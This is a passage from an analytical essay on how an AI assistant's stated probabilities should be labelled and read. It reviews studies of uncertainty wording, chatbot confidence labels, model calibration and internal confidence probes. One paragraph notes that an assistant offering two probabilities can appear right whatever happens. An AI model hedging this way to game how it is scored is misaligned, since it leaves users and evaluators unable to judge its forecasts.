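| "I don't know" | 32% | 100% |
| "There will be no catastrophe", using Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
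| "There will be no catastrophe", using Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

In the first case, both experts have some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, so their combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32, which is higher than either expert's alone. In the other two cases, the experts partly contradict each other. They agree on a catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which leaves 0.29 in conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03 / 0.71, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

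So two unlabeled percentages can combine into a Belief of 3% or 32%. Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but he recommends also asking them how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it won't. An assistant could answer those two questions in plain words, such as "I would say 25%, but I have very little evidence either way."

Lohn acknowledges that the different rules for combining evidence are an important shortcoming and that some produce paradoxical results. Experts also have more practice at estimating probabilities than at estimating Belief and Plausibility, so their figures for these may be less accurate. He argues that the main purpose is to communicate the risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

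Lohn's vocabulary would cause trouble for an assistant. He considers the familiarity of "belief" and "plausibility" an advantage, but most people would take "my belief is 17%" to be a credence. In the die example, a credence of 17% in a star would be much too low for anyone who thinks the unseen sides might have stars. An assistant would also need to say whose assessment the three numbers describe, because "the evidence supports this to degree 0.2" needs a source as much as "20%" does.

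### Length, attention and decisions that need one number

Labels make answers longer, mostly by adding a second number and a reason. Naming one source adds almost no length, since "Analysts average 70%" is no longer than "There is a 70% chance". The added length matters because developers are trying to shorten answers. According to Releasebot, on the day OpenAI published the October Model Spec, it changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give many users more concise responses.

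The assistant can save separate probabilities for when the difference matters. Suppose its own estimate of a rate cut is 55% and analysts average 70%. If the user would wait for a cut at any probability above 40%, both numbers lead to the same choice, and one labeled number is enough. This is close to a rule of thumb in the "Express uncertainty" section of OpenAI's Model Spec, which is to mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. The assistant won't always know the user's threshold, so a large difference is worth mentioning anyway. If the assistant has no information beyond the analyst survey, it can say "Analysts average 70%, and I have nothing to add", which also warns the user not to count the same evidence twice.

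Users may ignore the labels, and someone skimming an answer may remember only "70%". The research on confidence levels is mostly about professionals or people whom researchers asked to pay attention, and experiments on wording have had mixed results. Giving two numbers also lets people choose the one they prefer, so a borrower who wants to wait can quote the analysts. But a label that most users ignore still helps the few who check, and it lets critics know whether to look up a survey or collect the assistant's past forecasts, which they can't tell from "70%" alone.

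An assistant that gives two numbers can also look right whatever happens. The 70% looks better if the bank cuts rates, and the 55% looks better if it doesn't. Developers can prevent this by scoring the assistant only on the number it presents as its own.

Many decisions need a single number. The borrower choosing whether to fix the rate or wait can't act on both 55% and 70%, so the assistant should make clear which number it would act on. That should be its all-things-considered credence, which already includes the analysts' view and any relevant frequency. The assistant should give the survey's 70% to help the user judge the 55%, not as an equal alternative.

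Saying which probability is meant is harder in software. OpenAI notes that some developers' applications read the model's output directly and need it in an exact format. A program that requires a number between 0 and 1, for example, can't use a sentence about analysts. The developer can instead fix the meaning once, by asking for "the mean of the latest analyst survey" or "your own probability" and naming the data field to match. The app's users will know what the number means only if the developer shows them the label too.

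## How people read a stated probability

In experiments, people hear "I am 70% sure" as the speaker's opinion and "there is a 70% chance" as a more objective claim. It is much less clear whether they take the second to mean expert consensus or objective chance, and only a few studies have looked at how users read such numbers from an AI.

### Uncertainty in the mind and in the world

In 1982, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished internal uncertainty, which people attribute to their own minds (such as whether they answered a trivia question correctly), from external uncertainty, which they attribute to the world (such as whether the home team will win). People can think about external uncertainty by looking at the particular case (how strong are these two teams?) or at a class of similar cases (how often has each team beaten the other?). Fox and Ülkümen (2017) summarize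 the distinction in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*.

Kahneman and Tversky also suggested a test. The uncertainty is external if "the probability is" sounds right, and internal if "my probability is" sounds better. They offered this as an intuition, without data.

Internal uncertainty roughly corresponds to credence, and external uncertainty to objective chance. Expert consensus fits neither category, because it is in other people's minds. Most later experiments have the same gap, so they are better evidence of whether people take a stated probability as a belief or a fact than of whether they take it as a consensus.

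In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) expected people to use confidence statements ("I am 90% sure") for missing knowledge and likelihood statements ("I think there is a 90% chance") for randomness. They found 965 expressions of uncertainty in two years of New York Times articles. Of the predictions based on calculation or logic, 94% were likelihood statements, compared with 51% of those based on intuition or given no stated basis.

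They then tested listeners. In one experiment, 128 students read ten pairs of statements, such as Colin's "I am 70% sure I'll win the poker tournament" and Shane's "I think there is a 70% chance I'll win the poker tournament". The students had to say which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. The main analysis covered 105 students, excluding those who ever attributed both thoughts to the same speaker. On average, they made the predicted match on 7.8 of the ten items, compared with the 5 expected from guessing.

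So listeners can tell the two kinds of statement apart. But these students had to choose between the two versions side by side, whereas a user normally sees only one and has no reason to wonder why the assistant didn't use the other.

The wording of a question can also affect the number people give. In another experiment by Ülkümen and colleagues, 299 students estimated whether a friend called Tom had worn a cap the day before. They had a vague or clear impression of seeing the cap, and they knew how often Tom wore one. Students who completed "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the impression, while those who completed "there is a __% chance" gave more weight to Tom's habits. Each difference accounted for only 3% or 4% of the variation in answers, and the average answer was about the same for both wordings.

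Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, found a similar effect with 75 basketball fans. The fans gave the Chicago Bulls an average 72% chance of beating the Detroit Pistons when asked about a single game. The average was 63% when the question also listed two other dates on which the teams would meet. These results are about people producing probabilities, not reading them, but they suggest that "how sure are you?" and "what is the chance?" are not quite the same question.

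### "I am" against "there is"

Ülkümen and colleagues mostly used sentences that mention the speaker, such as "I think there is a 90% chance". Assistants often leave the speaker out. Fox and Ülkümen tested both differences at once by asking 192 people to rate eight sentences about rain tomorrow that all used the figure 80%.

One rating, from 1 to 4, was for how objective the sentence seemed. The other, also from 1 to 4, was for whether the speaker seemed to be thinking about the current signs of rain or about how often such signs lead to rain. The table gives the average ratings for four of the sentences:

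| Sentence | Opinion (1) to objective (4) | Current signs (1) to similar cases (4) |
|---|---|---|
| "I am 80% sure" | 2.08 | 2.33 |
| "I'd say there is an 80% chance" | 1.81 | 2.47 |
| "It is 80% sure" | 2.89 | 2.32 |
| "There is an 80% chance" | 3.01 | 2.40 |

Across all eight sentences, leaving out the "I" raised the objectivity rating by 0.99 points, a large effect on a scale three points long. Using "chance" or "probability" instead of "sure" or "certain" did not significantly change the objectivity rating. It raised the similar-cases rating by 0.13 points, which is statistically significant but tiny.

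Adding "I'd say" to "There is an 80% chance" lowered its objectivity rating by 1.2 points. People rated the resulting sentence as even more subjective than "I am 80% sure". A developer who wants users to interpret a probability as the assistant's own credence could therefore largely achieve this by having the assistant add "I'd say".

But the top of the objectivity scale, 4, was labeled "objective facts, computation, and/or consensus". People would have chosen it whether they thought the sentence reported what forecasters agree on or a property of the atmosphere. The experiment shows that people hear "there is an 80% chance" as more than an opinion, but it can't show whether they hear it as expert consensus or objective chance.

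Fox and Ülkümen ran their study as part of a dispute with the psychologists Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen. Løhre and Teigen had published five studies in 2016 comparing "I am X% certain" with "It is X% certain" or "There is an X% probability". They concluded that the choice between "I" and "it" was perhaps more important than the choice between words like "certain" and "probability". Fox and Ülkümen objected that Løhre and Teigen had never varied the two choices independently. They argued that the pronoun affects how subjective a statement seems, the choice of a word like "certain" or "probability" affects what kind of reasoning people infer, and neither is more important.

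Løhre and Teigen replied that a statement seems subjective because the pronoun shows who or what is uncertain. Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017), in *“I am uncertain” vs “It is uncertain”*, also criticize Fox and Ülkümen's sentences. "I think there is an 80% probability" contains two hedges, "I think" and "80% probability", while "There is an 80% probability" contains one. The extra hedge could explain some of the difference in ratings. Both sides agree on the point most relevant to an assistant, that "I" makes a probability sound more subjective.

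### Which wording people trust

In one of Løhre and Teigen's studies, described by Juanchich and colleagues, people judged how probable success had to be before they would advise a patient to take a new treatment. They accepted 60% when the wording was impersonal, but wanted about 69% when it was "I am X% certain". If an assistant's estimate is 65%, the wording could decide whether a user recommends the treatment. One experiment found that wording also affected how knowledgeable the speaker seemed, but two others found no difference.

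Older, unpublished work by Craig Fox and Bertram Malle seems to show the opposite, but the two results are compatible because Fox and Malle compared two first-person statements. Between 60% and 70% of their participants preferred a house that an expert was "95% sure" would survive an earthquake to one that the expert believed had a "95% chance" of surviving. Most people preferred to follow the confidence statement when the speaker was a professor and the likelihood statement when the speaker was an undergraduate.

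Juanchich and colleagues wanted to change only the pronoun, so they used phrases without numbers, such as "I am almost certain" and "It is almost certain". In one experiment, 256 French speakers read football predictions from a member of the public called Leo. They judged the impersonal predictions to be more statistical, by about a third of a standard deviation, and more informative, by just under half. The pronoun affected what they thought the prediction was based on, but not how probable they thought Leo considered a win.

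In their last experiment, 81 psychology students read predictions from either an expert, who followed the league closely, or a novice, who hardly followed it. The expert seemed more knowledgeable when he said "I am", and the novice when he said "It is". Willingness to bet followed the same pattern but narrowly missed statistical significance. The sample was small, but the result fits Fox and Malle's. People may want a personal judgment from an expert but prefer a statement that sounds like fact from anyone else.

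The effect of an assistant saying "I" on users' trust may therefore depend on whether they regard it as an expert. The experiments did not test this, because all of the speakers were human.

Speakers use "it is" for more than chances and settled opinion. Juanchich and colleagues had 131 students at a Norwegian university choose the more natural wording for ten statements. The students chose "I am" 88% of the time for known facts, such as Toulouse being in France, and 37% of the time for matters that nobody can currently know. About half preferred "it is quite certain" for life on other planets, where there is neither a consensus nor a frequency to report. In one imagined conversation, 64% answered "I am" with "I am" and 70% answered "it is" with "it is", so the pronoun may often reflect what the other person just said.

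Another result suggests that readers make limited use of the distinction between "I am" as a report of belief and "it is" as a report of fact. Juanchich and colleagues had 212 people rate how much two television forecasters disagreed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.70 for "I am" and 3.64 for "it is". The researchers had expected lower ratings for "I am", because two forecasters can report different beliefs without contradicting each other about the facts.

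### A 30% chance of what?

People who interpret a probability as a frequency may still misunderstand what it is a frequency of. In a survey published in 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists normally mean that it rains on 30% of days that follow conditions like today's. A majority chose this meaning only in New York. People in the four European cities judged it the least appropriate of the options. They preferred "it will rain 30% of the time tomorrow", followed by "it will rain in 30% of the area".

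These readings lead to different decisions. Someone who expects rain for 30% of the day will take an umbrella, while someone who expects rain on 30% of such days may leave it at home. People heard "there is a 30% chance" in weather reports every day, and many still disagreed about what it meant. We shouldn't assume it will be clearer from an assistant, on a subject where users have had no such practice.

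In all the survey's multiple-choice answers, the 30% was a quantity of rain, not the forecaster's belief or the level of agreement among forecasters. But in his book *Risk Savvy* (2014), Gigerenzer recalls a woman in New York who took the figure as expert consensus, thinking that three meteorologists expected rain and seven didn't.

### What users make of a chatbot's confidence

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) come closest to asking users what an AI's percentage means. They interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, and showed them a chatbot's answers about a medication's side effects. The answers carried labels such as "85%" and "30%".

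All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its stated confidence meant. Some thought 85% was the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was correct, or as how closely the answer followed its source. Some thought it measured agreement among sources. One said that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between interpretations during the same interview.

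Suppose an answer makes twenty separate claims and is labeled "85%". A user who reads the label as a probability thinks the answer is probably right, while one who reads it as the share of claims that are true expects three of them to be false. Someone who takes it to mean the answer has already been checked doesn't look for mistakes.

Some people read the stated probability as the probability that the answer is correct, which could be the model's own credence. Others read it as agreement among sources, which is a kind of consensus. The remaining readings don't match credence, expert consensus or objective chance. Nobody seems to have read the number as an objective chance, but the question was about a drug's known side effects, where an objective chance would have had little to describe.

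Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is. The materials may also have suggested some of the readings. In one design, the chatbot said that "reliable sources agree", and another included an explanation that the rating depended on the quality of the sources. Participants may have mentioned sources because they had just read about them.

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health questions, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked answers. They more often looked for information online or read the chatbot's sources.

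A later experiment showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer, right or wrong, about a physics problem, snake plant care or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw no sign of confidence, and others saw a high or low rating given as words, a percentage or a phrase such as "Plant experts agree". On average, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the stated confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. This 0.15-point difference combines all the formats and did not vary significantly between them.

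This is a very weak response if people took the percentages as probabilities, because an answer that is 85% likely to be right should seem much more accurate than one that is 30% likely. Participants may have ignored the label, distrusted it, or relied on their own judgment of the answer. They weren't asked what they thought the label meant, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The study includes a rough comparison between a chatbot's own confidence and an appeal to consensus. People who saw sources together with phrases like "Plant experts agree" felt best informed about how accurate the answer was, rating this 3.50 out of 5, against 3.34 for people who saw a confidence rating in a speech bubble. But they didn't rate the answer itself as significantly more accurate. Because the sources and the phrase appeared together, we can't tell which helped.

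Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, percentages produced the lowest initial trust, slightly but significantly below "high confidence" and "low confidence" labels. The format no longer affected trust once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants still penalized overconfidence, with trust falling by an average of 0.57 points after a high rating and 0.41 after a low one.

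### When a hedge changes what users do

Whether people rely on an answer matters more than what they say about its label. Kim and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of hedges in an AI's answers to medical questions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports their finding that "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while an impersonal hedge saying there was uncertainty worked less well.

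This fits the research on human speakers. "I'm not sure" expresses the assistant's doubt about its own answer. An impersonal hedge could mean that the whole subject is uncertain, in which case the answer might still be the best one available. Kim and colleagues' result suggests that users notice when an AI says "I", but it doesn't prove that this difference in meaning is the reason.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested displays of uncertainty instead of phrases. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer, a third saw its uncertainty about each step of the argument, and a fourth saw words shaded by how unlikely the model had been to choose them.

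| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The bar for the whole answer, the display closest to an assistant's "I am 70% sure", made people less sure of themselves without changing how often they agreed with the AI. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more, which is worrying because the probability that a model will choose a word isn't the probability that a claim is true. For example, a model can split its probability between two synonyms, so that each word gets a low probability even when the claim is very likely to be true.

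People who saw the uncertainty of each step also checked less. They opened the accompanying links for 32% of the answers, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and ran fewer web searches. Some may have treated the display as if the checking had already happened, as one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees described.

Kim and colleagues found that a verbal hedge reduced reliance on wrong answers, but Villavicencio and colleagues found no such benefit from a number. The studies differed in format, model and participants, so they don't show that verbal hedges work better than numbers. The model in the later study was also often overconfident when it was wrong, and an overconfident number gives users little reason for caution.

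### How likely is "likely"?

Assistants often state probabilities in words such as "likely". A user who knows whose probability the word expresses may still not know how high it is. Three recent comparisons of people and models seem to disagree about how serious this problem is.

*When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* (Ballon, 2026) describes a University of Southern California study in which Mayank Kejriwal, Zhisheng Tang and Ke Shen had models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assign numbers to 17 phrases, such as "likely", in dozens of scenarios. For 13 of the phrases, the models' numbers differed significantly from people's. People typically took "likely" to mean about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it near four-fifths. GPT-4's numbers were sometimes further from people's than those of the older GPT-3.5.

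*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) is more reassuring. It asked 19 newer models, up to GPT-5.5, what probability each of eleven words expresses, and compared their answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the words in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. People also disagree with each other about that word, with some putting it near zero and others near 50%.

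The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. In both, models gave higher numbers than people did for words in the middle of the scale. Kejriwal and colleagues emphasize that the differences are statistically significant, while Petridis and colleagues emphasize that the overall pattern is close. The studies also used different models and tasks, with the words shown in sentences in one and alone in the other.

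When a model uses a word for a higher probability than people do, users will underestimate the probability it is reporting. If an assistant estimates that a treatment has an 80% chance of working and writes "likely", a patient may take that to mean 67%. A patient who would accept the treatment only above 75% will then turn it down, even though the assistant's estimate was high enough. Conversely, if a doctor writes "likely" to mean 67%, a model that converts the word to a number will overestimate the doctor's probability.

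Petridis and colleagues also found that the probabilities people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% rather than 100%, while those the models assign add up to about 96%. So if a doctor says that failure is "unlikely", people infer a probability of success 15 points higher than if the doctor says that success is "likely". For the models, the difference is only about 4 points. A model that swaps one phrase for the other while editing an email may therefore change the meaning for readers, even though it treats the two phrases as nearly equivalent.

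Some models used probability words inconsistently. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked it to choose a word for that number, and then asked it separately what number the word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original and Claude Opus 4.5's was within 6.6. Four small models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

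The third comparison comes from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested how GPT-4o uses such phrases without asking it what they mean. GPT-4o was given a list of them to use while answering science questions, and the researchers then calculated which value for each phrase best predicted whether the answer was right. "Very likely" came out at 36%, against 85% for people, and plain "likely" at zero. The 36% is closer to a measure of how often GPT-4o was right when it used the phrase than to its definition of the phrase. A model can define "very likely" as about 85% and still attach it to answers that are usually wrong.

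The most extreme values may also come from very little data. Duan and colleagues fitted the values on only 300 questions from each set, and they note that estimates for rarely used phrases are unstable. Telling users that GPT-4o means "impossible" when it writes "likely" would be a mistake.

Models also have trouble separating a speaker's probability from their own. Petridis and colleagues describe an experiment by Belem and colleagues (2024) in which models estimated the probability a speaker was expressing. The models gave the same phrase a higher number when they believed the speaker's claim than when they didn't. People do this too, but much less. An assistant that summarizes an expert's "probably" may therefore pass on a mixture of the expert's credence and its own.

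Kejriwal suggests that assistants put a numerical range next to words like "likely". That would tell users how high the probability is, but not whether it is the assistant's own credence, expert consensus or objective chance.

### The question these studies leave open

Participants in these experiments were never shown an assistant's forecast and asked whether it reported the assistant's belief, the experts' view or a chance in the world. Fox and Ülkümen put consensus and objective fact at the same end of one scale. Warren and colleagues let people explain a percentage in their own words, but they interviewed few people, and the percentage was about an answer, not a forecast. The studies of reliance also used questions with known answers, so they provide evidence about confidence in answers but little about forecasts of rain, elections or interest rates.

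Asking people directly what a stated probability means might not work well, since many have probably never thought about it and would pick whichever option sounded best. A better test would look at what they count as a mistake. Participants could read an assistant's statement that "there is a 70% chance" of a rate cut, and then learn that analysts had already put the chance at 50%. Those who took the 70% as expert consensus should say that the assistant misreported it. Those who took it as the assistant's own belief should say that the assistant and the analysts disagree. Those who took it as an objective chance should say that at least one of them is wrong, and might want to know how often the bank has cut rates in similar conditions.

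Repeating the test with an AI assistant that says "I'd say there is a 70% chance" would show whether "I'd say" affects readers as much as it did when a human forecaster used it. The effect might be smaller, because some users may not believe that a machine has opinions. They could take even an "I'd say" estimate as the result of a calculation or a summary of what the assistant found online.

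## What a model's stated probability tracks today

A language model is trained on text in which many people write "I'm 90% sure", and it could imitate them without being 90% sure itself. We therefore need to know whether an assistant's "70%" is connected to anything else about the model, such as how often its answers are right or the decisions it makes, before we ask whether the number means credence, expert consensus or objective chance.

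### Asking, sampling and reading output probabilities

Keeling and Street describe three ways of measuring a model's confidence. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. They can ask who directed it 100 times and count the answers, so that 95 answers of "David Fincher" suggest 95% confidence. Or they can ask whether Fincher directed it and read the model's output probability for "Yes". (A model writes by giving every possible next token, a word or part of a word, a probability and then drawing one at random.)

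Keeling and Street argue that researchers who call a model "75% confident" literally mean that it has that credence, because many of them want models to be honest about their own internal states. A model could be well calibrated just by copying a well-calibrated person, and these researchers don't count that as honesty. Keeling and Street also argue that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models have them, they argue, the three methods may not measure them, in which case most published statements about models' confidence could be false.

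One objection to asking a model for its credence is that it samples its words at random. A model that answers "75%" might have answered "60%" on another try, so we can't rely on a single report to match its credence. This is a good reason not to treat one report as exact, but a noisy report can still be informative, and we can test how noisy it is.

Repeated sampling depends on settings that the user chooses. One of them, temperature, controls how strongly the model favors its most probable tokens. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the model's raw scores for the possible tokens, the probability of token k at temperature T is:

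pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / the sum over all tokens i of exp(xᵢ / T)

Suppose a model answers "Fincher" 80% of the time and "Tarantino" 20% at a temperature of 1. The same model would answer "Fincher" 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% at 2, though its credence presumably hasn't changed. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, with no other filter on which tokens the model can draw. But they still see no explanation of why the frequency of an answer should reveal a credence. For example, the models that "flipped" heads every time would count as certain that a coin lands heads.

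A model assigns its output probabilities to tokens, and there are several ways to derive a credence in a claim from them. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 60%, "Absolutely" 10%, "No" 15%, "Probably" 12% and irrelevant words 3%.

| Rule | Confidence that Fincher directed the film |
|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 60% |
| Add up all the words that mean yes | 70% |
| Divide that by the total for yes and no | 70 / 85 ≈ 82% |

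None of these rules uses the answer "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. It isn't clear how to combine a 12% chance of writing "Probably" with whatever probability the word expresses. Rewording the question can also change all the figures.

Sampling and output probabilities are also not independent measures. Sun and Zhang (2026) prove in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* that at a temperature of 1, the average output probability of an option, read at the word where the model commits to an option, equals the share of runs in which the model picks it. Reading the output probabilities takes fewer runs, about a twentieth as many in their main experiment. But because the two methods measure the same thing, agreement between them doesn't confirm that either measures a credence.

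### Four conditions for a belief

If no single method can be trusted, it helps to know what a belief would have to look like. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the model's apparent beliefs are mostly true on subjects where we would expect it to know the answers.
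- **Coherence:** they fit together logically, obey the rules of probability, and don't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** the model represents truth in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on them in deciding what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these conditions for patterns inside a model, not for the percentages it states. They thought internal evidence was more promising because models couldn't be paid for good forecasts, had no clear preferences and did little except produce text. Researchers often look for such patterns by training a probe, a small separate program. It takes the model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a sentence) and predicts something from them, such as whether the sentence is true.

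Accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a probe has found a model's representation of truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that could tell true sentences from false ones, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had found something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark also found some evidence against uniformity, since models can represent truth differently even for positive and negated statements about cities.

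Researchers need to know the right answers to test accuracy, so they use settled questions. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this rules out future events and disputed claims, such as whether string theory is correct. On settled questions, the true answer is also the one the scientific community accepts. A probe that seems to detect what a model believes could therefore be detecting what the model represents scientists as believing. Likewise, if a model says it is 99% sure that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, it could be reporting its own credence or the expert consensus, because both would give that number.

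### Calibration across 15 models

If a stated probability reports a credence, it should at least be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. With every answer, the model had to give a probability from 0 to 100 that the answer was correct.

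The researchers wrote the questions themselves and kept them private, so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter were puzzles about moving objects, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Others asked for calculations or for a particular word in a well-known book. The last quarter were "unknowable" questions, such as one about the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026.

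Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 (lower is better). One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always said 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse.

The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't isolate how well the model's stated probabilities distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It is useful to compare each model's score with the score it would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its probability for every answer. For a model that is right 76% of the time, this is 0.76 × 0.24 ≈ 0.182.

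| Respondent | Correct answers | Actual Brier score | Score from always stating overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6's probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's did, although the two models had the same Brier score. The human volunteer's probabilities did this better than either model's. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better by giving 55% every time. Its probabilities were mostly near 25% or above 80%, and they had little to do with whether its answers were right.

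Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, but newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both older Gemini 2.5 models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort, so extra reasoning helped only up to a point.

The unknowable questions give the best evidence of where the numbers come from. Strong models tended to say 25% on these questions, even though they guessed correctly far more often than that. The prompt had told them that 25 "means you are guessing randomly among the 4 options", so a model could produce this pattern without estimating anything, by classifying a question as a guess and writing down the number assigned to guesses. ffrench-Constant and colleagues accept that the stated probabilities may partly reflect how models follow instructions.

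Good calibration shows that a model's stated probability contains information about its accuracy, but not that the model is reporting a credence. The model might be well calibrated because it has learned which kinds of question people tend to get wrong, as Keeling and Street's example of the imitator suggests.

### Two signals inside small models

Some models contain better information about their accuracy than their stated probabilities convey. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examined the internals of three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). It tested them on questions about mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions.

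They first had a model answer each question 50 times without mentioning confidence, then trained a probe to predict from its activations how often it was right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy, so the activations contained a fairly good estimate of how likely the model was to be right.

Miao and Ungar then had the model state its confidence without answering the question, and trained another probe to predict the stated number. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes it stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the model, so the pattern that predicted accuracy was almost completely separate from the one that predicted stated confidence.

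This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. The result means that the probes found no clear relation. Probes pointing in different directions can also give related readings, because some activations tend to rise and fall together. Finding the directions another way, by subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values, gave a similarity of up to 0.26.

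In that second comparison, the similarity fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response. At that value, the direction for high stated confidence pointed partly away from the direction for high accuracy. This matters because assistants usually give an answer and a confidence level together.

Miao and Ungar tested whether the confidence direction affected what the models wrote by adding it to the activations or subtracting it. Adding it raised Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. The direction therefore influences the stated number, but under Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" condition, a belief must also affect decisions and answers. Miao and Ungar also used the internal accuracy signal to correct the stated number. This greatly improved calibration,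 which suggests that the original number left out much of the information in that signal.

Hedging words seem to be no closer to internal confidence. In Duan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's "very likely" was a poor predictor of right answers, and in Ulmer and colleagues' study, models hedged much more for a monarch. But neither study examined the models' internals.

### Do stated probabilities predict choices?

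People reveal their credences partly through what they do. Someone who says there is a 90% chance of rain but leaves the umbrella at home either doesn't mind getting wet or doesn't really expect rain. On a view philosophers call interpretationism, a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three tasks. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result.

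For each case, a model gave 16 separate responses. One was a numerical probability, two were ratings on a five-point scale, and 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to test the patient or vote the player out. Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single hidden number for each case, z, could account for all of them. They assumed that the chance of the model choosing "yes" in decision j depends on z in a simple way:

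log(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ + βⱼ × log(z / (1 − z)), with βⱼ above 0

Here p is the probability that the model chooses "yes", and αⱼ and βⱼ describe how it responds to decision j. Because βⱼ must be positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. If the model's responses were unrelated to each other, no value of z would predict them.

For the most capable models, z predicted responses well. Smolin and Wilder estimated it from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. Given two cases in which the model responded differently, the predictions ranked them correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the predictions also remained accurate for an area or a way of asking that was not used to fit the statistical model.

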